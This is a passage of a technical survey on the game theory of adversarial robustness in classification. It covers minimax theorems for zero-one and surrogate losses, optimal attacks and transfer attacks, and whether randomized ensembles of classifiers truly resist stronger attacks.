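Calibration compares losses at one input at a time, so it leaves out the overlaps between balls around different inputs. The game between learner and adversary accounts for these overlaps, and a minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a value. Pydi and Jog proved such a theorem for the zero-one loss in 2021. Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to surrogate losses in 2022; their paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

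### The zero-one theorem

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* analyzes a version of the game in which the learner picks a region A of the input space and predicts +1 inside it and −1 outside. The learner's loss against an attack (P₁′, P₀′) is the error rate P₁′(Aᶜ) + P₀′(A), where Aᶜ is everything outside A. For inputs in ℝᵈ, Pydi and Jog proved that this game has a value and that an optimal region and an optimal attack exist, so it has a saddle point.

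The value, which is the lowest adversarial risk, can be described in terms of optimal transport. It equals the largest amount of positive mass that can be paired with an equal amount of negative mass at distance 2ε or less. The adversary can move both members of a pair to their midpoint, where no classifier labels both correctly. In the two-point example, with mass 0.7 at +1, mass 0.3 at −1 and ε = 1, all 0.3 of the negative mass can be paired with positive mass at distance 2, so the value is 0.3.

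Pydi and Jog also prove that the game has a value in more general metric spaces, as long as any two points have a midpoint. In these spaces, they do not guarantee an optimal region, and they guarantee an optimal attack only when the two classes have equal mass. Both players can still get as close to optimal as they like.

Let v(A) be the mass of negative examples that the adversary can move into A. The proof in ℝᵈ uses the inequality v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B), which holds because an example that can be moved into A ∩ B can be moved into A and into B. Set functions with this property (and some continuity) are called 2-alternating capacities, and Huber and Strassen developed a minimax theory of hypothesis testing for them in 1973. Pydi and Jog showed that v is such a capacity, so the theory applies to adversarial perturbations.

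It is somewhat unclear which distributions the theorem covers. Frank and Niles-Weed quote it with the assumption that both classes have densities. The extended version of January 2022 doesn't state this assumption, but it lets the learner choose any Lebesgue-measurable region, and a distribution without a density need not assign a probability to every such region. The density assumption matters because a finite training set has no density. Frank and Niles-Weed avoid the problem by working with Borel functions and arbitrary finite Borel measures.

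### Why a classical minimax theorem does not suffice

The usual tool for a game like this is Sion's minimax theorem. It applies when each player chooses from a convex set and at least one of the sets is compact. The payoff must be quasiconvex and lower semicontinuous in the minimizing player's choice, and quasiconcave and upper semicontinuous in the maximizing player's. (A function is quasiconvex if its value at any weighted average of two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points.) Under these conditions, the order of moves does not affect the game's value. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) relies on the fact that only one set must be compact when it applies the theorem to a game that trains generative models.

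The adversary's set of allowed attacks, the W∞ ball, is convex because a mixture of two allowed attacks is also allowed, and it is compact under weak convergence of distributions. The payoff is also linear in the attack, so the difficulties come from the learner's functions.

The convexity condition fails for non-convex losses. For example, when the labels at an input are evenly split, the scores ρ and −ρ each have conditional risk 1/2 under the ρ-margin loss, but their average, 0, has conditional risk 1. In the zero-one game, the learner chooses regions, which cannot be averaged. Pydi and Jog give this as their reason for not using Fan's minimax theorem, which has a similar convexity condition.

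Semicontinuity fails even for convex losses if the learner may use any measurable function. Suppose that φ(f(x)) is 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. If the adversary places the positive examples at 1/n and lets n grow, the loss per example is 1 for every n but drops to 0 in the limit, which violates upper semicontinuity.

For a convex loss, restricting the learner to bounded continuous functions satisfies the conditions of Sion's theorem. Against any fixed attack, these functions can achieve an expected loss arbitrarily close to that of the best measurable function, so the minimax equality extends to all measurable functions. This argument does not cover the sigmoid or ρ-margin loss, which are nonconvex. It also does not show that an optimal function exists for the learner, because the learner's set of strategies is not compact.

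The duality result in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) shows the importance of compactness. The paper starts from a reformulation of zero-one adversarial training as ordinary error plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary, and expresses the penalty as a supremum over random steps of length at most ε. When the penalty applies to continuous functions, a compactness argument shows that a best random step exists. For bounded measurable functions, the paper uses only steps with a density, which do not form a compact set, and usually none of them attains the supremum.

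### The theorem for surrogate losses

Frank and Niles-Weed keep the usual assumptions on φ (non-negative, non-increasing, tending to 0) but weaken continuity to lower semicontinuity, which here means that φ takes the lower value wherever it jumps. They do not require convexity. Under these conditions

min R^ε_φ(f) = max ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′).

The minimum is over all Borel functions f, which may take the values +∞ and −∞, and the maximum is over all attacks in the W∞ balls. As before, η′ is the probability of the positive label in the attacked data. Both sides have optimal solutions. (Frank and Niles-Weed note that Li and Telgarsky proved the existence of an optimal function at the same time, starting from adversarial Bayes classifiers.)

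The zero-one theorem is not a special case of the surrogate-loss theorem, which assumes that the loss is lower semicontinuous. The zero-one loss 1[α ≤ 0] violates this assumption because it takes the higher value at its jump. The variant 1[α < 0] satisfies the assumptions, but it assigns zero loss to a score of zero under either label, so the constant function 0 has zero loss.

The proof starts from the equality between the average supremum of a function g over ε-balls and its largest integral over the W∞ ball. The integral is at most the average supremum, because mass moved from x to a point x′ in its ball contributes g(x′), which is no larger than the supremum over that ball. For the reverse inequality, one can move all the mass at each x to a point T(x) in its ball where g is within δ of its supremum over that ball. Choosing a measurable T is delicate, and Frank and Niles-Weed use a measurable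 selection theorem to do it.

Since moving second is never a disadvantage, the maximum above is at most the minimum, an inequality known as weak duality. The rest of the proof establishes the reverse inequality.

### The convex relaxation

At each x, the score f(x) fixes two numbers: the loss φ(f(x)) on a positive example and the loss φ(−f(x)) on a negative one. Frank and Niles-Weed let the two numbers vary separately. They replace φ∘f with a free function h₁ and φ∘(−f) with a free function h₀. Writing S_ε(h)(x) for the supremum of h over the ball around x, they minimize

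Θ(h₀, h₁) = ∫ S_ε(h₁) dP₁ + ∫ S_ε(h₀) dP₀

over non-negative pairs that satisfy

ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C*_φ(η) for every x and every η in [0, 1].

Any real score satisfies this constraint because C*_φ(η) is the lowest conditional risk, so the relaxed minimum is no higher than the original. The relaxed problem is convex for any φ, because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema and the constraint is linear in h₀ and h₁.

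For the ρ-margin loss, real scores produce pairs (h₁, h₀) along two sides of a square, from (0, 1) through (1, 1) to (1, 0). The relaxed constraint reduces to h₀ + h₁ ≥ 1, which also allows (1/2, 1/2). No single score has a loss of 1/2 under both labels, but choosing between ρ and −ρ by a coin flip gives that loss on average. For a convex loss, the relaxation makes no real difference, because the losses in every allowed pair are at least as large, under both labels, as those of some single score (possibly an infinite one).

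### Fenchel–Rockafellar duality

Because the relaxed problem is convex, a classical theorem of convex analysis applies. The Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem concerns the sum of two convex functionals Θ and Ξ on a normed space. If both are finite at some point and Θ is continuous there, then

inf [Θ(z) + Ξ(z)] = max [−Θ*(z*) − Ξ*(−z*)],

where z* ranges over the dual space and Θ*(z*), the convex conjugate, is the supremum of ⟨z*, z⟩ − Θ(z) over z. The theorem also guarantees that some z* attains the maximum.

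Frank and Niles-Weed first assume the data lie in a bounded region and restrict h₀ and h₁ to continuous functions on the points within ε of that region. The dual space then consists of pairs of finite signed measures, which will serve as attacks. They let Ξ be 0 for pairs (h₀, h₁) that satisfy the constraint and +∞ for all others.

The two conjugates reproduce the adversary's problem. For non-negative measures, Θ*(P₀′, P₁′) is 0 if both lie in their W∞ balls and +∞ otherwise. If turning P₁ into P₁′ requires moving some mass farther than ε, the integral of some continuous h under P₁′ exceeds its worst-case integral under P₁, and scaling h up makes the difference arbitrarily large. The other term, −Ξ*(−P₀′, −P₁′), is the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data, ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′). So the relaxed minimum equals the adversary's maximum, and an optimal attack exists.

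This argument does not extend directly to all of ℝᵈ, because the natural function space there contains only functions that vanish at infinity, and such functions cannot satisfy the constraint far from the origin. Frank and Niles-Weed instead cut the data off at a large radius, apply the bounded result, and let the radius grow. A compactness theorem for measures then gives a limiting attack that is optimal for the full data.

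### From the exponential loss to every other loss

It remains to find a real function f whose risk equals the relaxed minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed do this first for the exponential loss, where the best score ½ log(η/(1 − η)) is unique for each η and strictly increases with η. They take a sequence of pairs (h₀, h₁) whose value approaches the relaxed minimum. Duality forces these pairs towards the lowest conditional risk wherever an optimal attack puts mass, and uniqueness then makes a subsequence converge there. A limiting argument yields an exact minimizer of the relaxed problem. After lowering h₀ as far as the constraint allows, they define

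η̂(x) = h₀(x)² / (1 + h₀(x)²).

This formula inverts the best exponential score, for which h₀ = √(η/(1 − η)). The attack determines η*, the label probability under the attack, only where it puts mass, but the suprema in R^ε_φ range over whole balls. The function η̂ extends η* to every other point within the adversary's reach.

The optimal attack moves each positive example to a point where η̂ is lowest in its ball, and each negative example to a point where η̂ is highest. The proof of this property uses the exponential loss, but the property itself involves no loss at all. For any other loss φ, let α_φ(η) be the smallest score that minimizes the conditional risk at η. It never decreases as η grows, so the function

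f*(x) = α_φ(η̂(x))

has its lowest score in each ball where η̂ is lowest and its highest score where η̂ is highest. The same attack is therefore a worst case for f*. And wherever the attack puts mass, f* has the lowest conditional risk. Its adversarial surrogate risk thus equals the adversary's payoff ∫ C*_φ(η*) d(P₀* + P₁*), and by weak duality both must be optimal.

This last step does not require the loss to be convex. Once we have η̂ and the attack from the exponential loss, the step uses only weak duality and the monotonicity of α_φ. So even for the non-convex ρ-margin loss, being able to choose pairs like (1/2, 1/2) does not lower the minimum.

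### Complementary slackness and the saddle point

The theorem comes with a test for optimality that convex analysis calls complementary slackness. A function f* minimizes R^ε_φ and a pair (P₀*, P₁*) is an optimal attack exactly when two conditions hold. The first is

∫ φ(f*) dP₁* = ∫ S_ε(φ(f*)) dP₁ and ∫ φ(−f*) dP₀* = ∫ S_ε(φ(−f*)) dP₀.

The second is

η*φ(f*) + (1 − η*)φ(−f*) = C*_φ(η*) at almost every point of the attacked data.

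Under the first condition, no other attack gives f* a higher expected loss. Under the second, no other function has a lower expected loss against this attack. Together, the conditions make f* and the attack a saddle point. Every optimal function forms a saddle point with every optimal attack, so neither player needs to know which optimal strategy the other will use.

The reason is short. Let V be the value of the game, fix an optimal attack, and let L(f) be the surrogate risk of f on the attacked data. Then for every f

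R^ε_φ(f) − V = [R^ε_φ(f) − L(f)] + [L(f) − V].

The first bracket measures how far the fixed attack falls short of the strongest attack on f, and the second measures how far f falls short of the best reply to the fixed attack. Neither can be negative, so when f is optimal and the left side is zero, both brackets are zero, which gives the two conditions. When f is only nearly optimal, both brackets are small, which constrains the surrogate loss but not the signs of the scores.

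The two-point example shows the theorem at work under the logistic loss. The adversary moves both classes to 0, where the positive label now has probability 0.7. The best logistic score there is log(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847, and its conditional risk is

0.7 ln(10/7) + 0.3 ln(10/3) ≈ 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611.

So this attack guarantees the adversary a risk of at least 0.611. If the learner uses the constant score 0.847 everywhere, moving an example doesn't change its loss, so the risk is 0.611 under every attack. The two bounds are equal, so the attack and the constant score form a saddle point.

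Any function c(x) = ln(7/3) + kx with k ≥ 0 has the same optimal risk as the constant, because its lowest score on the positive ball [0, 2] and its highest score on the negative ball [−2, 0] both occur at x = 0, where the score is ln(7/3). The table compares several choices.

| Function | Logistic risk when both classes move to 0 | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial error | Error on unaltered data |
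|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(7/3) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ln(7/3) + 5x | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x + 0.5 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.7 | 0 |
| ln(7/3) − x/5 | 0.611 | 0.796 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first two functions perform equally well against the adversary but very differently on unaltered data, where the constant function mislabels every negative example. The last function slopes the wrong way. Moving both classes to 0 still gives it a loss of 0.611, but the adversary can raise the loss further by moving positive examples to 2 and negative examples to −2.

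Complementary slackness also works for continuous data. Frank (2025) uses it to find optimal attacks on two Gaussian classes of equal mass and variance. If the means are more than 2ε apart, the attack shifts each class by ε towards the other. For means of 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.5, the attacked classes have means of 0.5 and −0.5, and the best logistic score is f(x) = x. This score increases with x, so moving a positive example to x − 0.5, as the attack does, lowers its score as much as possible. Without an adversary, the best score would be 2x, which has the same sign everywhere but twice the magnitude.

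An adversary who moves first may have to split the mass at a single point to maximize the risk. Suppose that positive examples of mass 0.5 are at 0, negative examples of mass 0.25 are at each of −2 and 2, and ε = 1. The best attack moves half of the positive mass to −1 and half to 1, and moves the negative examples to the same two points. Each point then has equal positive and negative mass, and the logistic risk is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the adversary had to keep the positive mass together, it could match it with only one of the two negative groups, and the risk would be 0.477. Frank and Niles-Weed derive from a 2014 result by Jylhä that an optimal attack need not split mass when both classes have densities and the norm is strictly convex, like the Euclidean norm. They leave open whether this extends to the maximum norm, which is common in experiments on images.

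### Why the minimizer may need infinite scores

In the two-point example, every optimal score at 0 is finite because both labels occur there. If ε shrinks to 0.5, the balls become [0.5, 1.5] and [−1.5, −0.5], which no longer overlap, so only positive labels occur in the first and only negative labels in the second. The logistic loss approaches zero as the scores grow in magnitude with the correct sign, but no finite score makes it zero, so the minimizer is +∞ on the positive ball and −∞ on the negative one.

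This can also happen when the classes overlap. Under the sigmoid loss, the best score is infinite whenever η is above 1/2, so the original two-point game also requires a score of +∞ at 0. The hinge loss never requires an infinite score, since a score of 1 or −1 is always enough.

Frank and Niles-Weed later showed that allowing infinite scores does not lower the infimum of the surrogate risk, although real-valued functions may not attain it. A sufficiently flexible network with finite outputs can therefore approach the surrogate optimum, but for losses like the logistic it may need ever larger scores to do so.

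### Attacks that do not depend on the loss

The construction of f* also implies that any attack that is optimal for the exponential loss is optimal for every loss that meets the assumptions, so the adversary can choose one attack without knowing which loss the learner minimizes. The function η̂ doesn't depend on the loss either. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, also connects η̂ to the zero-one problem, where predicting +1 wherever η̂ exceeds 1/2 gives an adversarial Bayes classifier.

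An attack can be optimal for some losses but not others. In the two-point example, suppose the adversary moves all the negative mass to 0 but only 0.5 of the 0.7 positive mass, and leaves the rest at 1. The zero-one value is still min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, and the hinge value is still twice that, so this attack is optimal for both losses. But its logistic value is only 0.529. Moving the remaining positive mass to 0 would raise the logistic value to 0.611 without changing the zero-one or hinge value.

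The converse does hold if the surrogate is consistent in ordinary classification. Frank proved in 2025 that an attack that is optimal for such a surrogate is also optimal for the zero-one loss. This can fail without consistency, as it does for the kinked loss of Bartlett and colleagues, which is convex but not consistent. Suppose all the data lie at 0 with evenly split labels, and ε = 1. Leaving the data in place gives a zero-one value of 0.5. Another attack moves positive mass 0.3 and negative mass 0.2 to 1, and the rest to −1, which reduces the zero-one value to 0.4. But the kinked loss has C*_φ(η) = 1 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, so both attacks are optimal for it.

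For the logistic, hinge and other consistent losses, an adversary who solves the surrogate problem also solves the problem of maximizing errors.

### What this suggests about transfer attacks

An attack computed against one network often fools a different network with the same task. Such transfer attacks matter for security because the attacker needs no access to the target network. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their theorem might explain why attacks transfer. In the theorem, every optimal attack is a strongest attack on every minimizer of the adversarial surrogate risk, so adversarial examples may be a property of the data distribution more than of a particular model. They argue that one would expect the same attack to succeed against a network whose risk is close to the minimum.

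The decomposition above makes this argument precise. Under a fixed optimal attack, every function has a surrogate risk of at least V. So if a network's adversarial surrogate risk is within δ of V, its surrogate risk under the fixed attack is within δ of its risk under the strongest attack on that network. A lower bound also holds for the error rate of every classifier, which is at least 30% in the two-point example when both classes are moved to 0.

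This argument correctly explains why some attacks must transfer, but it does not account for all transfer. Ordinary training does not minimize adversarial risk, so a network trained that way can have an adversarial risk far above V, and the strongest attack on it may exploit flaws that other networks lack. The argument is also vacuous when the classes are more than 2ε apart, because V is then zero, every allowed attack is optimal, and the theorem does not imply that any attack causes an error.

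The attacks also differ in origin. An experimenter usually computes a transfer attack from the gradients of one trained network, whereas an optimal attack depends on the distributions of both classes. Connecting the two would require showing that attacks on well-trained networks approximate an optimal attack. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open both this question and how to compute optimal attacks.

### All measurable functions, not one network class

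In the theorem, the learner can choose any Borel function on ℝᵈ. The proof requires this freedom because it defines the score separately at each point, by f*(x) = α_φ(η̂(x)). A fixed network architecture may be unable to represent f* or anything close to it, and the minimax equality can fail when the learner is restricted to a smaller class of functions.

The order of moves can affect the loss for linear functions with weights of length 1, the class in the first calibration results. In one dimension, the class contains only f(x) = x and f(x) = −x. Let all examples be positive and located at 0, with ε = 1. If the learner moves first, the adversary moves every example to whichever of the points −1 and 1 has a score of −1, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.313. If the adversary moves first, it does best by sending half of the examples to each point. Whichever function the learner then picks,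 half of the scores are 1 and half are −1, so the average loss is 0.813, which is 0.5 lower than when the learner moves first. If the learner could use any measurable function, a large constant score would bring the loss close to zero in either order.

If the learner can use any weight between −1 and 1, the game in this example has a value again. The learner plays weight 0, the adversary leaves the data in place, and the minimax and maximin risks both equal ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Sion's theorem applies here because the class and the loss are both convex. The functions that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually requires a larger network. For a fixed architecture, the theorem therefore guarantees neither a value nor a saddle point, but its value V is still a lower bound on the adversarial surrogate risk of every network.

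## 2020–2023: What a randomized classifier gains under a surrogate loss

In the game restricted to f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, the adversary gained 0.5 in logistic loss by moving second. A learner can win this back with a mixture, a randomized classifier that draws the scoring function fᵢ with probability qᵢ. The worst-case loss of such a mixture on a positive example at x is

sup Σ qᵢ φ(fᵢ(x + h)),

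where the supremum is again over shifts h of length at most ε. The average is inside the supremum, so a single shift has to work against all the functions at once. With the zero-one loss in place of φ, this is the highest probability of error that one shift can cause.

### The case for mixing classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, built a mixture of two networks. They trained the first adversarially, perturbed the training images to fool it, and trained the second in the ordinary way on the perturbed images. The mixture uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 of its range, they reported 55% accuracy under attack, against 42% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were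 40% and 26%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing, because the network that scored 42% is not the one used in the mixture. According to the paper's supplement, the mixture's own first network scored 46% alone, and a mixture built on the 42% network scored 52%. Mixing therefore added 9 or 10 points, depending on the first network, rather than 13.

Their theorem concerns a modified game in which the adversary is penalized λ per unit of mass it moves and may not randomize. Mixing any classifier with a small share of the best response to its strongest attack then strictly lowers the penalized risk. The theorem depends on the penalty, because the original classifier must keep a weight α above 1 − λ. The improvement in the proof is at most 1 − α, so it is smaller than λ and vanishes as λ goes to zero.

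Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both players randomize. They proved that the game then has a value for any class of classifiers, provided the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Fan's minimax theorem applies even when the loss is not convex, because the expected loss of a mixture is linear in its probabilities. The zero-one loss meets the two conditions if the scores are continuous, but the logistic loss meets them only if the scores are bounded.

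They also gave two algorithms for finding the best probabilities for L fixed classifiers. One of them alternates between finding the strongest attack on the current mixture and shifting probability away from the classifiers that do badly under it. After T rounds, the best mixture so far is within 2δ + 2B√(L/T) of the optimum, where B bounds the loss and δ is the error in computing the attack. But finding the strongest attack is NP-hard even for a mixture of linear classifiers. The other algorithm replaces the worst case with a soft maximum over sampled perturbations,

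τ log(average of exp(expected loss/τ)),

which is smooth and convex in the probabilities. A small τ brings this close to the true maximum, but the bound on the sampling error grows like e^(B/τ). With τ = 0.001, the value in their image experiments, that factor is e^1000 even if the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no practical assurance.

Meunier and colleagues trained both the networks and their probabilities with a heuristic that extends adversarial training. It attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and periodically adjusts the probabilities. The training attack maximizes the expected cross-entropy, an unbounded surrogate that the theorem doesn't cover. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks (a standard image architecture) beat adversarial training by a little over one percentage point without losing accuracy on clean images.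 Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four took twelve times as long. Each result is the better of two runs, so a gain of one point is hard to interpret.

### A stronger attack on the same mixtures

These accuracy figures depend on how well the attack searches for mistakes. Both groups' attacks followed gradients of a smooth loss, after averaging either the losses or the networks' outputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that maximizing the expected loss can miss perturbations that fool a mixture.

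Suppose a positive example lies at the origin of the plane, and a randomized classifier uses f₁ = 1 + x₁ or f₂ = 1 + x₂, each with probability 1/2. An adversary can move the example a distance of up to ε = 1.1. Moving it 1.1 to the left makes f₁ negative, so the mixture errs half the time, with an expected logistic loss of 0.529. Moving it the same distance diagonally, down and to the left, lowers both scores to 0.222. The expected loss is then higher, at 0.588, but neither function errs. An adversary who maximizes the expected loss therefore chooses the diagonal move, and the mixture appears perfectly robust.

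Their attack, ARC, checks for mistakes directly. It goes through the classifiers in order of their probability and estimates the shortest shift that would fool each one. It then keeps a new shift only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For two-class linear classifiers, they proved that ARC finds a harmful shift whenever one exists and all the classifiers get the clean input right. They trained new mixtures with the two-network recipe and obtained these accuracies:

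| Data and network | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, expected-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ImageNet attack may change each pixel by at most 4/255. Under ARC, every mixture did worse than the adversarially trained network it contained, and the best choice of probabilities was to always use that network. The older attack didn't fail because it searched too little. Ten random restarts can only increase the expected loss it reaches, but the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 mixture rose slightly, from 62.80% to 62.95%.

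The one-point gain of Meunier and colleagues rests on attacks that also follow the expected loss, so it is open to the same objection.

### When mixing does help

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers has a lower adversarial error than either one. Let e₁ and e₂ be their adversarial errors. Let p be the share of examples on which the adversary can fool either classifier, but not both with the same shift. Mixing helps exactly when

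p > |e₁ − e₂|.

The best mixture then draws each classifier with probability 1/2, and its error is (e₁ + e₂ − p)/2. If the condition fails, always using the stronger classifier is optimal. Probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1 are therefore never the unique optimum.

The two-network recipe makes this condition hard to meet, because the second network is trained only to resist attacks on the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the second network's own adversarial error at 100%. If that is right, the original 55% cannot be a worst-case accuracy. The first network resists attack on at most 46% of images. On those, the adversary can fool the second network instead, which leaves the mixture right with probability 0.8. On the other 54%, the adversary can fool the first network, which leaves the mixture right with probability at most 0.2. The mixture's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 0.46 × 0.8 +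 0.54 × 0.2 = 47.6%.

For M classifiers with errors e₁ ≤ … ≤ e_M, the mixture's error is at least the smallest of the ratios e_k/k and at most e_M. Mixing two networks that each have 50% error could in principle lower the error to 25%. With real networks the error stays far above that, because an attack on one usually also fools the other.

Their training method, BARRE, starts from an adversarially trained network and adds further ones, training each on images that attack the whole mixture, including the new member. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, all tested with ARC, the accuracies under attack were:

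| Classifier | Accuracy under attack | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 48.7% | 1 |
| Mixture of independently trained networks | 51.4% | 1 |
| BARRE mixture | 52.1% | 1 |
| Averaged scores (an ensemble method called MRBoost) | 52.2% | 4 |

Mixing gives a gain of about three points rather than thirteen, and most of it comes from training several networks independently. A BARRE mixture of two networks reached 50.5%. If the second network had the same error as the first, p would be only about 3.6% by the formula above.

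Averaging the four networks' scores is just as robust as drawing one of them, but takes four times the computation per prediction. The main advantage of the mixture that survived testing is therefore its cost. (It still has to store all four networks.)

### Averaging scores under a convex loss

Under a convex surrogate, averaging is always at least as good as mixing. By Jensen's inequality, at every point within the adversary's reach,

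φ(Σ qᵢ fᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ φ(fᵢ).

Taking the supremum over shifts preserves this inequality, and the same argument with −fᵢ covers negative examples. The averaged function's adversarial surrogate risk is therefore no higher than the mixture's.

Suppose the adversary can move a positive example to either of two points. One function assigns these points scores of −1 and 3, and a second function assigns them 3 and −1.

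| Classifier | Scores at the two points | Worst-case logistic loss | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1, 3 | 1.313 | 1 |
| f₂ | 3, −1 | 1.313 | 1 |
| Even mixture | f₁ or f₂ at random | 0.681 | 1/2 |
| Averaged scores | 1, 1 | 0.313 | 0 |

Either shift gives one function a margin of −1 and the other a margin of 3, so the mixture's loss is the average of log(1 + e) and log(1 + e⁻³). Averaging the functions' scores instead gives a single classifier that is correct under either shift.

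Here the surrogate loss and the error fall together, but Jensen's inequality guarantees only the fall in surrogate loss. Take two equally common positive examples, A and B, far enough apart that a function can be constant over the adversary's reach around each one. Let f₁ be −3 around A and 1 around B, and let f₂ be 1 around A and −3 around B. Each function has an error rate of one half, and so does their even mixture. The averaged function scores −1 around both examples and is always wrong, yet its logistic risk is 1.313, compared with 1.681 for the mixture. The logistic loss falls a lot when a score rises from −3 to −1, even though the label is still wrong.

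In this case, the nonconvex ρ-margin loss correctly ranks the mixture ahead of the averaged scores. With ρ = 1, averaging the scores instead of randomizing raises the loss from 0.5 to 1. More generally, a mixture's adversarial error never exceeds that of its worst member, while averaged scores have no such guarantee.

These surrogate risks are far above the minimum, which is zero for this data. Even a surrogate risk close to the minimum does not always guarantee a near-minimal adversarial classification risk, because no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

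### No gain over all measurable functions

If the learner may use any measurable function, mixing cannot lower the optimal surrogate risk at all, even for a non-convex loss. Write D for the adversary's best guaranteed payoff when it moves first, V_mix for the lowest adversarial surrogate risk of any mixture, and V_single for the lowest risk of any single function. Then

D ≤ V_mix ≤ V_single.

The left inequality is weak duality. D is the same whether or not the learner may randomize, because against a fixed attack some member of a mixture does at least as well as the mixture's average. The right inequality holds because a single function is a mixture with one member. For two classes, the minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed gives V_single = D, so all three numbers are equal. The zero-one theorem of Pydi and Jog gives the same conclusion for adversarial error.

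This changes how to read the example Meunier and colleagues use to motivate mixing. Negative examples of mass 0.5 are at 0, positive examples of mass 0.25 are at each of −1 and 1, and ε = 1. The two classifiers are f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2, and the adversary can make either one, used alone, wrong on all the data. Against an even mixture, the adversary can still make both classifiers wrong on every positive example by moving it to 0. But moving a negative example makes at most one of them wrong, so the mixture's error is 3/4.

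The constant function −1 does better than the mixture. It classifies every negative example correctly and every positive one incorrectly, so its error is 1/2 under any attack. No classifier, deterministic or randomized, can improve on this, because the adversary can move every example to 0. The mixture helps only because the learner has no other functions to choose from.

### What mixing gains in a restricted class

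For a fixed class of functions, V_single can be strictly larger than D, and a mixture can close the gap. In the game with only f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, an even mixture has a logistic loss of 0.813 when the adversary moves the example to −1 or 1, and less in between. Its worst-case loss therefore equals D, the loss the adversary can guarantee by moving first.

Averaging the two functions instead gives the zero function, which does better still but lies outside the class. If the class contains all such averages and the loss is convex, mixing can't improve on the best single function. Meunier and colleagues prove a version of this for bounded losses that are convex in the classifier's parameters, which isn't the case for neural networks.

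Their simulation shows a gap of this kind. They placed negative points in a cluster around the origin of the plane and positive points in clusters centred 3 units to either side. They drew ten random linear classifiers, each with an ordinary training error below 40%. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once ε exceeded 2. A linear boundary can separate the negatives from only one of the positive clusters, so different classifiers are robust on different parts of the data. They didn't compare the mixture with a nonlinear classifier, which could be robust on both sides at once.

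### If the adversary sees the draw

All these gains require the adversary to choose its perturbation before it knows which function the learner has drawn. Dbouk and Shanbhag state this as an assumption: the draw is independent of the input, and the adversary can't tamper with it. If the adversary sees the draw first, it can attack the chosen function, and the loss becomes

Σ qᵢ sup φ(fᵢ(x + h)).

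This is the average of the individual worst-case losses. Its average over the data is at least the adversarial risk of the best single member, whatever the loss or the class. In the example with scores −1 and 3, the mixture's logistic loss rises from 0.681 back to 1.313, and its error rises from 1/2 to 1.

An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need to see which network was drawn. Suppose a perturbed image fools the mixture with probability 1/2 and the system draws a new network for every query. If the attacker submits the image ten times, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 99.9%. The adversarial risk counts only one attempt, so it is better suited to a camera that reads a road sign once than to an online service that accepts unlimited queries.

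Adding random noise to the input, which amounts to mixing infinitely many classifiers, also depends on hiding the draw from the attacker, but it can give guarantees that don't rely on testing particular attacks. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, show that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of Euclidean length r changes the probability of error by at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A shift of length σ can add at most about 38 percentage points to the error. On CIFAR-10, they report a guaranteed accuracy of 45% for shifts of length 0.5, with 82% accuracy on clean images.

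A learner can keep part of the benefit of randomization even if the adversary knows every random draw. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) make many draws once, fix them, and let the resulting classifiers vote. If the set of allowed perturbations is finite and there are enough voters, then with high probability the vote's adversarial error is at most about twice that of the randomized classifier. The factor is two because the vote fails mainly where an attack fools at least about half of the voters. The bound is useful for a randomized classifier with 5% error, but almost uninformative at the 48% error of the best CIFAR-10 mixture above, where it allows an error of about 96%.

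They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks whose first layer contains random filters. Under projected gradient descent, a vote among 11 networks with fixed filters had 63.0% accuracy, against 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. They trained each of the 11 networks for its own filters, which the theorem doesn't cover. Accuracy rose to 67.0% under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally stronger. This suggests that the attacks were far from the worst case, so the half-point advantage is weak evidence.

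## 2022–2023: Which losses are consistent for every data distribution

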